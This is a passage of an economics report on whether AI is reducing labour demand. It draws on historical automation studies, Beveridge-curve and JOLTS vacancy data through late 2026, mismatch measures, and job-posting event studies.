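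The working paper also uses help-wanted advertisements as a rough measure of vacancies. After a changeover, advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20%, while those for stenographers and secretaries didn't change. The total number of advertisements in the city might therefore not have shown the fall in demand for operators, because demand for other kinds of work was rising at the same time.

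Feigenbaum and Gross think this new demand arose because employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper or better telephone service can't explain the demand, because telephone rates usually went up after a changeover and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment fell after a changeover.

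Workers displaced by language models may have fewer other jobs to move into than telephone operators did. Mechanical switching did not affect typists' jobs, but a language model can do part of the work in many desk jobs at once. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone automation affected a relatively small share of employment. They also point out that operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs now at risk are likely to, and that local economies still adjusted.

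The slow rollout made the study possible. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), by the same two economists, examines why AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switchboards using technology from the 1880s. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. ChatGPT became available across the United States on the same day, so researchers can't compare a city that has it with one that doesn't. Instead, they mostly compare occupations, which differ from each other far more than Lawrence and Lowell did.

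### The automation scare of the early 1960s

US unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961 and stayed between 5% and 6% in 1962 and 1963, although the economy was growing. Many people blamed automation. Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist, told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that technology had shifted demand away from workers with little schooling. He argued that higher spending would create shortages of educated workers long before it put the rest back to work. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, led by Walter Heller, blamed weak demand and wanted a tax cut.

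Vacancy data could have helped settle the argument. Killingsworth's view implied many unfilled jobs for educated workers alongside the unemployment, while the Council's implied that vacancies were scarce nearly everywhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran trial vacancy surveys in the mid-1960s, but they did not lead to a lasting national series. Two decades later, Abraham and Katz (1984), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, still had to rely on newspaper advertising because they lacked continuous, comprehensive vacancy data.

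Events did more than data to settle the matter. Congress cut taxes in 1964, military spending rose with the Vietnam War, and unemployment fell below 4% in 1966. That year a national commission concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* that slow growth in demand had kept unemployment high, while technology had helped determine which workers lost their jobs. The fall in unemployment was imperfect evidence, since the draft was also taking young men out of the civilian labour force. But unemployment could hardly have fallen so far if automation had made millions of people unemployable.

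That test would be hard to repeat for AI. The 1960s boom was informative because unemployment was high when it began. US unemployment has been fairly low since 2023, and the main problem has been weak hiring.

### Lilien's claim and the vacancy test

In 1982 the economist David Lilien revived the structural view with a new measure. When demand moves from some industries to others, industries grow at very different rates, and people who lose jobs in shrinking ones take time to find work in growing ones. Lilien measured how far growth rates were spread out:

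σ = √[Σ (Eᵢ/E)(gᵢ − g)²]

Here Eᵢ/E is industry i's share of employment, gᵢ is its employment growth and g is growth in total employment. Years with a high σ also had high unemployment. Lilien concluded that shifts between industries caused at least half of the cyclical variation in US unemployment after the Second World War.

Abraham and Katz (1986) showed that an ordinary recession can produce the same pattern. Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size. Employment in services normally grows by 3% a year and employment in manufacturing by 1%. For each percentage point that output growth falls below trend, services lose half a point of job growth and manufacturing loses one and a half.

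| Invented year | Output growth relative to trend | Services jobs | Manufacturing jobs | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 points | +3.0% | +1.0% | 1.0 |
| Boom | +1 point | +3.5% | +2.5% | 0.5 |
| Recession | −4 points | +1.0% | −5.0% | 3.0 |

In the recession, σ triples because customers are spending less and manufacturing is more sensitive to that than services are. Customers haven't switched from manufactured goods to services. In the real US economy, too, sectors with slower long-run growth tended to be more sensitive to the business cycle. The correlation was −0.52 across 11 sectors between 1949 and 1980.

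If demand has moved between industries, the growing ones should have jobs they can't fill, so vacancies should rise along with σ and unemployment. In a recession, vacancies should fall as σ rises. Abraham and Katz tested this with an index of help-wanted advertising in 51 large newspapers. The index fell when σ rose, which pointed to weak overall demand.

Their 1984 version adds a simulation in which only overall demand changes. The simulated σ had a correlation of 0.29 with unemployment, close to the 0.28 in the actual quarterly data. Both the simulated and actual σ were more strongly correlated with the change in unemployment than with its level, as one would expect if σ mostly reflected the onset of recessions.

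Reallocation could still contribute to unemployment without driving the business cycle. *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered* measures reallocation by how much share price performance varies between industries. By that measure, reallocation explains about 40% of postwar US unemployment on average, but the business cycle explains much more of its variation over time.

A serious weakness of the vacancy test for AI is that it assumes jobs lost in one industry reappear as openings in another. If firms cut back on clerks and no other employer expands, vacancies fall and the test wrongly indicates a recession. Even if other employers do expand, vacancies may barely rise, because firms post fewer openings when suitable workers are harder to find. Falling vacancies therefore can't rule out automation, though a rise in both vacancies and unemployment would be good evidence of reallocation.

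Some research on AI still uses Lilien's approach. Ahn and Carollo measure how much the chance of finding a job varies among workers, and examine how much of that variation AI accounts for. They control for labour market tightness and conditions in each industry to guard against the problem that Abraham and Katz identified.

### Why the Beveridge curve moved between 1959 and 2023

An outward shift in the Beveridge curve does not necessarily indicate structural change. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) describes work by Peter Diamond and Ayşegül Şahin on data going back to 1951. They found that the US curve had shifted outward several times without any major structural change in the labour market or lasting rise in structural unemployment.

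Barlevy and colleagues find that from 1970 the Beveridge curve moved outward by about three percentage points of unemployment and stayed there for most of the 1980s, mainly because more people were entering unemployment. The large generation born after the war was young and changed jobs often, and many women were joining the labour force. As that generation settled into steadier jobs and women's careers became less interrupted, fewer people entered unemployment, and by the 2000s the curve was further in than it had been in 1970.

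Firms were also computerising their offices and factories at this time. Judging by the Beveridge curve alone, the labour market seemed to be getting healthier in the 1990s, because the demographic changes hid any effects computers had on particular occupations.

After the Great Recession of 2007–09 the curve moved outward again, this time because unemployed people found work more slowly than the number of vacancies would suggest. Of the possible causes Barlevy and colleagues discuss, longer unemployment benefits seem to have mattered little. Long spells out of work, which can erode skills and put employers off, probably mattered more. Employers also recruited less actively for their vacancies, for instance by raising their standards or spending less on the search. This weaker recruiting added about two percentage points to unemployment in 2010 and one point in 2012.

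Less active recruiting makes the effects of AI especially hard to see in vacancy counts. A firm that isn't sure it will need an analyst next year can leave the advertisement up and wait for an exceptional candidate. The official survey still counts that vacancy, so the first sign of hesitation may be fewer hires per vacancy.

The pandemic brought a different kind of shift. Employers cut more than 20 million jobs in spring 2020, and unemployment reached 14.7%, yet the vacancy rate barely fell. Many of the laid-off workers soon returned to their old employers. From 2021, unusually many employed people wanted to change jobs, and monthly quits reached a record 3% of employment in spring 2022. These job-switchers competed with the unemployed for openings, and the larger supply of candidates encouraged firms to post more vacancies. Both effects raised vacancies relative to unemployment.

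Barlevy and colleagues attribute much of the fall in vacancies after the 2022 peak to workers becoming less eager to switch jobs. The fall had started by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A researcher who compares today's vacancies with the peak is therefore partly measuring the end of an unusual period of job-switching.

### Mismatch after the Great Recession

About half of the jobs lost in the Great Recession were in construction and manufacturing, and falling house prices made it harder to move for work. Many economists suspected that the unemployed had the wrong skills or lived in the wrong places. *Mismatch Unemployment* (Şahin, Song, Topa and Violante, 2014) tested this by calculating how many more hires there would have been if job seekers had been spread optimally across sectors.

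If matching works equally well in every sector, and vacancies and job seekers carry equal weight in the matching function, the share of hires lost to mismatch is

M = 1 − Σ √[(vᵢ/v)(uᵢ/u)]

where vᵢ/v and uᵢ/u are sector i's shares of vacancies and of job seekers. When the two shares are the same in every sector, M is zero. In the earlier example of office and care work, M is 0.10.

Şahin and colleagues used the official vacancy survey and a database of online job advertisements, and found that mismatch across industries and occupations explained at most a third of the rise in unemployment. Barlevy and colleagues estimated that mismatch contributed about one percentage point of unemployment to the shift in the Beveridge curve in 2010. Geographic mismatch mattered very little, despite the housing crash.

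Mismatch between sectors caused less than half of the rise in unemployment, even in a recession concentrated in two industries. But the method only detects mismatch between the groups it compares. If accounting firms stop recruiting trainees and compete for experienced accountants instead, accounting's share of vacancies can still match its share of job seekers while new graduates can't find work. Studies of AI's effect on jobs therefore need data on experience as well as occupation.

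### Computers and the decline of routine jobs

Computers and industrial machines are best at routine work, such as bookkeeping or assembling parts, in which people follow explicit rules. The share of working-age people in the United States with routine jobs fell from about 40% around 1980 to about 31% in 2014. The decline was uneven, although gradual improvement in technology might be expected to cause a gradual decline.

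In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2020) used monthly household survey data to see when routine jobs disappeared. About nine-tenths of the loss since the mid-1980s came during recessions or within a year of them. Routine employment had recovered after earlier recessions but did not after those of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, when total employment was also slow to recover. They calculate that total employment would not have been slow to recover if routine jobs had returned as they did after earlier recessions.

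Automation and a recession can therefore both explain the same job losses. A firm may have been able to automate a job for years but do so only when falling sales force it to cut costs. In the data, the losses would look like a response to the recession, and the only sign of automation would be that the jobs did not return.

There is evidence against this account too. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, industries with more routine work did not recover more slowly from recent recessions. Computers were available in all of these countries, so technology alone probably doesn't explain the jobless recoveries in the United States.

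In *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich, Nekarda and Siu (2020) matched people's answers to the US household survey from one month to the next to separate people leaving routine jobs from people entering them. Most of the decline in routine jobs came from fewer people moving into them from unemployment or from outside the labour force. Changes in young people's behaviour were especially important, while changes in the make-up of the population explained little.

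The fall in the number of people entering routine jobs is the closest precedent for what researchers now suspect of AI, that an occupation shrinks mainly because it stops taking people in. But flow data alone cannot show whether employers wanted fewer workers or some people stayed away because they had better options. Wages and vacancies help to tell the two apart, since a shortage of applicants should push both up.

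Job postings add evidence about what employers look for in applicants. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared online postings from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015 across US metropolitan areas. In areas the Great Recession hit hard, the share of postings with an education requirement rose by about five percentage points more than in areas it hit lightly. Requirements for experience and computer skills also rose more in the hard-hit areas.

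Employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work, so higher requirements alone don't prove that technology had changed the jobs. Hershbein and Kahn thought it had, because the requirements were still higher at the end of 2015, after most of the local differences in unemployment had faded, and because they had risen most where firms had also invested more in equipment. The effect was strongest in routine office occupations.

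Firms had therefore changed which workers they wanted to hire as well as how many. Counting postings alone would miss the change in which workers they wanted. It could also miss an effect of AI if a firm advertises as many jobs as before but no longer considers beginners for them.

### AI before language models

The AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions, such as which customers would cancel or which payments were fraudulent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) studied the effects of this AI using nearly all US online job postings from 2010 to 2018. They scored each establishment by how suitable the work in its occupations was for AI, then tracked its job postings.

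Postings for people with AI skills grew quickly, especially after 2015, and they grew faster in the more exposed establishments. Those establishments also reduced their hiring for other jobs relative to less exposed ones, and changed the skills they asked for. The fall in hiring did not appear with every measure of exposure. The four economists found no detectable effect on employment or wages at the level of whole occupations and industries.

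These findings are compatible. If the establishments adopting AI do a tenth of an occupation's hiring and cut that hiring by 10%, the occupation loses only 1% of its hires, a change that is hard to detect among others. Competitors may also hire the people that adopters no longer recruit. Ahn and Carollo note that research on this older kind of AI has generally found small net effects on employment and some reorganisation of tasks within firms.

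The lack of an aggregate effect by 2018 is weak evidence about the effect of language models, which can do a much wider range of work and which many more firms now use. Comparing establishments is still useful, because it can detect a change in hiring while adopters are too few to move national figures. But the comparison identified adopters partly by their job postings for AI specialists, which are now a less reliable sign of adoption. Companies that wanted AI in 2016 usually had to recruit specialists to build it, but they can now buy access to a language model for their existing staff without advertising any AI jobs.

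## Official vacancy surveys and the Beveridge curve since 2022

The US had no lasting national count of vacancies when economists argued about automation in the 1960s. It now has the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which covers the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, the pandemic and the years since ChatGPT's release. JOLTS is the best official evidence on US recruiting, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics designed it to track the whole economy, and it can't separate the jobs AI might do from the rest.

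### How the survey works

Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 21,000 workplaces how many openings, hires and separations they had. According to its handbook, it picks them at random within groups defined by region, industry, size and whether the employer is public or private. Most workplaces stay in the survey for 36 months, but those with at least 5,000 employees stay for as long as they remain that large.

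The survey does not classify openings by occupation, and its figures are published only for broad industries. A bank's openings for a teller, a programmer and a security guard all count as finance and insurance. If the bank gets its guards from an agency, those openings count under the agency's sector, professional and business services. That sector also includes law firms, software consultancies and cleaning contractors, so researchers can learn little from even a large change in its openings about which kind of work firms no longer need.

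The response rate for the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) has fallen from above 60% in the mid-2010s to about a third in recent years, which leaves roughly 7,000 workplaces to represent the country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives more weight to the workplaces that do answer, but this corrects for the missing ones only if they recruit in much the same way. The Bureau began adding monthly response rates to its public database in March 2026 (*JOLTS response rates have been added to the online public database*, 2026).

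The Bureau also cannot sample the newest workplaces, which take about a year to reach the list from which it draws its sample. It estimates their hiring instead, partly from how new firms behaved in earlier years. If start-ups now use AI to manage with fewer staff, those estimates might not reflect this at first.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each month's figures once, a month later, and recalculates five years of data every year when it publishes the January figures. The July 2026 edition of its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) cut the June estimate of vacancies by 177,000. Sampling error is larger. The Bureau's *Job openings estimated rate and level changes* (2026) sets the threshold for a significant monthly change in total vacancies at 517,000, at the 90% confidence level, and many of the monthly changes reported in headlines are smaller.

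### Hires that never appear as vacancies

The survey counts vacancies on one day a month, so it misses those that open and close between counts. In *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2013), Steven Davis, Jason Faberman and John Haltiwanger found that workplaces reporting no vacancies at the end of a month made 42% of all hires in the following month.

Some of these workplaces advertised a job and filled it within weeks. Others may have had no formal opening and hired a suitable person who happened to ask. When a firm stops hiring in either of these ways, the count of hires falls but the count of vacancies barely changes.

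Davis and colleagues also found that fast-growing workplaces fill each vacancy much more quickly than others. Firms vary how hard they recruit, for instance by offering more pay, accepting weaker candidates or answering applicants sooner, so their hiring can rise without a proportional rise in vacancies. When Davis and colleagues allowed for this effort, the Beveridge curve fitted the data better.

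Earlier research also found that hires per vacancy differed widely between industries, and they still do. In July 2026, restaurants and hotels made 1.09 hires for every vacancy open at the end of the month, while finance and insurance made 0.32. Ten new vacancies at banks therefore usually lead to far fewer hires than ten at restaurants, and the national vacancy yield can fall just because the mix of industries has changed.

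### From 7.5% to 4.6%

The US vacancy rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, fell to 4.0% in December 2025 and was back up to 4.6% in October 2026, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Hiring followed a different pattern. The January figures below come from *A JOLTing Labor Market Situation?* (O'Trakoun, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

| Month | Vacancy rate | Hiring rate | Hires per vacancy |
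|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 6.2% | 4.1% | 0.62 |
| January 2024 | 5.1% | 3.6% | 0.67 |
| January 2025 | 4.5% | 3.3% | 0.70 |
| January 2026 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.77 |
| October 2026 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 0.69 |

The hiring rate is hires in the month divided by employment. The yields for 2023 to 2025 are calculated from rounded rates, so they could be off by 0.02, while those for 2026 are calculated from the numbers of hires and vacancies.

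Hiring had stopped falling by January 2025, but vacancies kept falling for most of another year. Hires per vacancy rose, as the matching function predicts when vacancies become scarcer relative to job seekers. Layoffs played little part in these changes. In October 2026 employers laid off or discharged 1% of their workers, which Irwin describes as close to a historic low.

Unemployment rose from about 3.5% in early 2023 to 4.3% in January 2026, then fell to 4.1% in October. The 4 December jobs report showed a rate of 4.0% for November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the lower rate to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. If the labour force shrinks by a million, employment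 can fall by about 960,000 while the unemployment rate stays at 4%. Low unemployment is therefore weaker evidence of strong demand for workers than it would be if the labour force were growing.

Economists read the November report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought employers couldn't add many jobs because few people were left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw very little hiring in most industries. The wage data somewhat support Long's reading. A shortage of workers should push wages up, but hourly wages had risen by only 3% in a year when prices rose by 3.7%.

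### What October's vacancies can tell us

The October figures attracted attention because the new vacancies were in office work. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two sectors with many jobs that have high AI exposure scores. Total openings nationally rose by only 214,000, so openings in the other sectors fell on balance.

Much of this could be noise. The national rise was less than half the size the Bureau requires for significance, and the Bureau described openings as "little changed", according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The rise of 108,000 in professional and business services was also below the 247,000 needed under the thresholds the Bureau published for May.

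The rise in finance vacancies, from about 281,000 in September to 443,000 in October, does pass its threshold of 84,000. It is nearly twice that size, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. But finance vacancies often jump and fall back. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a drop of 120,000 for December 2025 and then a rise of 184,000 for January, larger than October's. By July the sector had only 285,000 vacancies, so October's level may be another brief peak.

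Over a longer period, the recovery in vacancies looks real. The national total rose by more than a million between December 2025 and October 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found April's rise of 731,000 statistically significant. The vacancy rate had already reached 4.6% in April before falling to 4.3% in June. Other evidence pointed to stronger demand. According to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025, and the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. November's loss of jobs weakens that case, as does the Bureau's downward revision of 78,000 to job growth in September and October.

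Another possibility is that vacancies are building up because firms fill them more slowly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) gives the numbers needed to check:

- September: 5.469 million hires ÷ 7.525 million vacancies = 0.73
- October: 5.365 million hires ÷ 7.739 million vacancies = 0.69

The yield fell by about 5%, but firms may not have become slower to fill vacancies. The yield counts a vacancy that opened on 29 October in full, though the employer had almost no time to fill it by the end of the month. Dividing October's hires by the vacancies open at the end of September instead gives 0.71.

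Between January and October, vacancies rose by about 12% and unemployment fell by about 5%, so tightness, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment, rose by roughly 18%. Under the square-root matching function, that increase alone should lower the yield from 0.77 to about 0.71. The actual yield was 0.69, and rounding and sampling error could account for the difference.

Firms may still be recruiting less actively for some posts. Online advertising makes it cheap to leave a vacancy open, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and some firms advertise with no immediate plan to hire. The yield doesn't rule this out, but the 2026 figures can be explained without it.

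The October vacancy figures are mildly reassuring about job displacement by AI. Vacancies at banks and consultancies rose, which should not have happened if these firms had stopped recruiting because software now did the work. But the survey can't show whether the new openings in finance were for junior analysts, experienced analysts or engineers who build AI systems.

### Whether the curve has shifted

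O'Trakoun estimated the Beveridge curve on data from 2000 to 2020 and found that the readings up to January 2026 fitted it. But October's vacancy rate was about 0.4 percentage points higher than a curve fitted only to the 2010s would predict from that month's unemployment rate.

Part of the disagreement comes from the months compared. In January the vacancy rate was 4.2% and unemployment 4.3%, while in October they were 4.6% and 4.1%. The years used to estimate the curve also matter. O'Trakoun tested whether recent months fell inside a band meant to contain 95% of points. The curve lay closer to the origin in the 2000s than after the Great Recession, so a band fitted to both decades is wider than one fitted to a single decade, and recent months are more likely to fall inside it.

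The curve equation from the theory section shows how much the predicted vacancy rate depends on the baseline. If the ratio of the separation rate to matching efficiency stays fixed, the unemployment and vacancy rates from a single past month determine the whole curve. The table lists the vacancy rates predicted at October's unemployment rate of 4.1% by four curves, each drawn through a different past reading.

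| Curve drawn through | Unemployment | Vacancy rate | Predicted vacancy rate | October 2026, relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 1.1 points above |
| 2019 average | 3.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.6 points above |
| March 2022 | 3.6% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 1.9 points below |
| January 2026 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 0.2 points above |

The US labour market appears worse at matching people to jobs than it was in 2000, but far better than it was in 2022. Neither comparison is a good test of AI, because the first covers a quarter of a century of other changes and the second begins at the height of the post-pandemic wave of job-switching.

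The comparison with January 2026 is more useful because little else had time to change. Vacancies rose and unemployment fell, almost along a single curve, and the remaining gap of 0.2 points is within the Bureau's margin of 0.3 points for a monthly change in the rate. O'Trakoun had warned in March that unemployment might rise if vacancies kept falling. Vacancies rose instead, so the fall in unemployment is consistent with the relation behind that warning.

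On the 2010s baseline, the curve may still lie slightly further out than before the pandemic. With vacancies at 4.6%, the equation for the older curve implies unemployment of about 3.8%, compared with an actual rate of 4.1%. All the causes of a shift together, including AI, would then have added about 0.3 percentage points to unemployment. Barlevy and colleagues estimate that mismatch alone added about one point in 2010.

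A small shift in the Beveridge curve doesn't prove that matching is as efficient as it was, because the curve doesn't move if separations and matching efficiency fall in the same proportion. Separations have been low since 2023, so data on individual job seekers are needed to check whether matching efficiency has fallen too.

### Vacancies for people who already have jobs

*The Dual Beveridge Curve* (2022), by Anton Cheremukhin and Paulina Restrepo-Echavarria, separates vacancies into two kinds. In this model, firms post some vacancies for the unemployed and others to recruit people from rival employers, and each kind has its own matching process. Only the first kind directly affects unemployment, whereas the standard curve treats every vacancy as one an unemployed person might fill.

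Suppose an economy has 4% unemployment and a 7% vacancy rate, with 3 points of vacancies for the unemployed and 4 points for people who already have jobs. If firms poach less and the second group falls to 1.6 points, the vacancy rate falls to 4.6%. Unemployment stays at 4% because the unemployed have the same openings as before. On the usual diagram, the Beveridge curve has shifted sharply inwards, even though nothing has improved for the unemployed.

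This offers a simple explanation of why US vacancies could fall so far after March 2022 with only a modest rise in unemployment. It is consistent with Barlevy and colleagues' finding that workers had become less eager to switch jobs.

In the same model, AI could make it harder for unemployed people to find work without changing the total vacancy rate. Suppose firms in the imaginary economy stop training beginners and compete for experienced staff, so vacancies for the unemployed fall from 3 percentage points to 2 while poaching vacancies rise from 1.6 to 2.6. The total is still 4.6%, but with square-root matching, the job-finding rate of the unemployed immediately drops by 18%. Likewise, the number of openings in finance in October doesn't show whether they are helping new graduates or are almost entirely for people who already work at another bank.

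The weakness of the dual curve is that nobody observes the split between vacancies meant for unemployed workers and those meant for people who already have jobs. JOLTS doesn't ask employers whom they hope to recruit, so the two economists have to infer the split from how many hires come from each group. Most firms would presumably take a good candidate from either. The model assumes a clean division for convenience, and the less accurate that assumption is, the less information is lost by looking only at total vacancies.

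### Low hiring with few layoffs

The low turnover in the US labour market is more puzzling. The hiring rate was 3.3% in January 2026. O'Trakoun estimates that before the pandemic, a rate that low would have accompanied unemployment of 6% to 10%, but actual unemployment was 4.3%.

Low hiring and low separations are partly the same fact, because the two totals can differ only by the change in employment. In July 2026, employers made 5.05 million hires and recorded 5.07 million separations. The Bureau adjusts the totals each month so that the difference matches the employment change in its much larger payroll survey. When employment is nearly flat and few people leave their jobs, firms have few departures to replace, so hiring has to be low whatever they think of AI.

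The main puzzle is why so few workers are leaving their jobs, since most separations are quits and workers usually quit more when unemployment is low. In *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (Cleveland Fed, 2026), Bruce Fallick notes that low hiring and low quits normally occur together in weak labour markets, when layoffs are high. He thinks the recent combination of low hiring, low quits and low layoffs continues a trend that began decades before language models.

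JOLTS starts too late to show that trend well, so Fallick uses a household survey and Census Bureau employment records. In both, hires and separations have been declining relative to employment since at least the mid-1990s. He cites earlier research that dates the decline to the early 1980s or before and finds it across many types of workers and sectors. People also move between states and change occupations less than they used to, and fewer take very short jobs. Perhaps half of the decline reflects an older and better-educated population, since older and more educated workers tend to change jobs less.

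Fallick's argument is a good reason not to treat low turnover as a sign of AI's effects. An economist who only compared the level of hiring in 2026 with that of the 2000s would blame AI for changes that began before most of today's software existed. If the argument is right, hiring probably won't return to its old level even if AI turns out to have no effect.

But researchers don't understand the other half of the decline, and a trend that takes decades can't easily explain the sudden drop in the hiring rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points in the two years to January 2025. The end of the post-pandemic hiring boom explains some of that drop, although hiring fell below its level in the expansions of the 2000s and 2010s. High interest rates and uncertainty about tariffs, which the ABC News report blames for the weak job growth of 2025, may explain more of it.

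A decline across nearly all kinds of work also wouldn't explain why hiring would fall faster in occupations whose work AI can do. Ageing and education would be poor explanations for a faster fall unless workers in those occupations had aged or gained education unusually fast. JOLTS doesn't report hiring by occupation, so it can't show whether hiring fell faster there. It doesn't rule out an AI effect, but it isn't evidence of one.

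### The euro area and the United Kingdom

Language models became available in Europe at about the same time as in the United States, but vacancies and unemployment moved differently there. In Eurostat's figures, the euro area's vacancy rate fell from above 3% in 2022 to just over 2% in 2025. The unemployment rate fell from about 6.7% to 6.3% over the same period. Because both rates fell, the Beveridge curve moved inwards, whereas worsening mismatch would have moved it outwards.

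The pattern in the United Kingdom looks more like an ordinary slowdown. The Office for National Statistics counted 1.3 million vacancies in spring 2022 and about 730,000 in late 2025, and unemployment rose from below 4% to about 5%. AI is one possible reason for the fall in demand for workers. Another is the April 2025 increase in employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage, which made entry-level workers in particular more expensive.

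The contrast makes it hard to argue that AI was the main reason all three curves moved. The same technology can still affect countries differently, for example because they have different industries or adopt it at different speeds.

### How large an effect the totals could hide

US totals up to October 2026 rule out a general collapse in demand for labour. Vacancies were rising, unemployment was low and employers were laying off few people. If AI had suddenly made large numbers of workers unnecessary, vacancies would have fallen, or unemployment or layoffs would have risen, even with the labour force shrinking.

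National vacancy totals could miss a sizeable effect on particular occupations. Suppose that a fifth of the 7.7 million US vacancies are in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and that firms withdraw a quarter of those vacancies. The country would lose about 385,000 vacancies, lowering the vacancy rate by about 0.2 percentage points. That would be a severe fall for anyone looking for such a job, but even if it all happened in one month, it would be below the 517,000 that the Bureau needs to call a monthly change significant. Spread over two years, it would average about 16,000 vacancies a month.

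Industry figures are a little sharper, though they don't line up neatly with exposure to AI. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates of vacancies for July of each year:

| Industry | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 157,000 | 96,000 | −39% |
| Finance and insurance | 303,000 | 285,000 | −6% |
| Professional and business services | 1,240,000 | 1,138,000 | −8% |
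| Accommodation and food services | 840,000 | 673,000 | −20% |
| Health care and social assistance | 1,295,000 | 1,438,000 | +11% |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 255,000 | 429,000 | +68% |
| All industries | 7,089,000 | 7,271,000 | +3% |

The information sector, which includes software publishers, film studios and telephone companies, fits the idea that AI is reducing recruitment. Restaurants and hotels don't fit it, because their vacancies fell by a fifth even though cooks and waiters have very low AI exposure scores. They lost 167,000 vacancies, almost as many as the 181,000 lost by the three office-based sectors together, which had far more to begin with.

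AI may also be creating some of the vacancies that keep the total up. Rainey links growth in manufacturing jobs to heavy investment in AI, and factories making durable goods had 174,000 more vacancies in July 2026 than a year before. If part of that increase comes from orders for data-centre equipment, AI could be reducing openings for copywriters while increasing them for electrical assemblers. The national vacancy rate would barely change, although few copywriters could take the new jobs.

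## Job postings compared across occupations

Online job advertisements describe the job, so economists can compare them by occupation, which the official vacancy survey doesn't allow. Two teams of Federal Reserve economists used them to look for an effect of AI, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, found little sign of an effect. Dodini and Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, written for the Dallas Fed, found that firms had cut postings most for work that AI can automate. Both teams took postings from the same database and scores for exposure to AI from Anthropic.

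### How advertisements become data

The database belongs to Lightcast, a company formerly called Burning Glass. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, its programs collect advertisements from more than 220,000 sources, mostly job boards and company websites, and the company then discards up to 80% as duplicates. The program for each site skips advertisements it has already collected from that site. Lightcast also compares job titles, employers and locations across sites, and counts matching advertisements that appear within 60 days of each other as one posting. If an employer advertised the same job on different sites every day for a year, Lightcast would count six postings.

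Software then assigns each posting to an occupation using a written rule, or a machine-learning model if no rule fits. Every month Lightcast recodes its whole history with the latest rules. This makes old and new postings comparable, but two teams that download the data a year apart may get different figures for 2019.

Other companies sell similar data. Textkernel supplies online adverts to the UK's Office for National Statistics, and Revelio Labs has its own US collection.

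Job postings and official vacancies come from different sources and also measure different things. An advertisement for ten call-centre workers normally counts as one posting, so the count stays the same if the employer advertises for only five the following year. Many studies count new postings over a month or quarter, while JOLTS counts the vacancies open on a single day. If jobs take twice as long to fill, the JOLTS figure can rise without an increase in new postings.

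Lightcast also misses many jobs that employers rarely advertise online. Dodini and Smith list farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services as underrepresented. *Complement or substitute?* (2024), a study of AI and skills, reports that Lightcast's figures overall follow the trend in JOLTS. But an OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources in large English speaking countries?*, found that the data matched official sources much better by region than by occupation or industry.

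Gaps in coverage distort a comparison over time if they shrink, but have little effect if they stay the same. For example, if restaurants that used to put a card in the window start advertising online, postings for cooks rise even though restaurants want no more cooks than before, and postings for office workers appear to fall relative to them.

### The event-study equation

Both Federal Reserve teams ran event studies. A simple version estimates

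ln Pₒₜ = aₒ + bₜ + Σₖ δₖ Hₒ 1[t = k] + eₒₜ

Pₒₜ is the number of postings for occupation o in quarter t. The term aₒ removes permanent differences between occupations, such as there always being more postings for nurses than for actuaries. The term bₜ removes anything that affects all occupations equally in a given quarter. Hₒ is 1 for highly exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, 1[t = k] is 1 in quarter k and 0 in all others, and eₒₜ is the variation the other terms don't explain.

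The equation has a δ for every quarter except the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release. Each δ measures how much the gap in postings between exposed and other occupations differs from the gap in that baseline quarter. A δ of −0.134 means that postings for exposed occupations, relative to the others, are 12.5% lower than in the third quarter of 2022.

These invented figures produce exactly that result:

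| Postings | Q3 2021 | Q3 2022 | Q3 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | 1,200 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Cooks | 1,050 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Copywriter postings per cook posting | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.875 |

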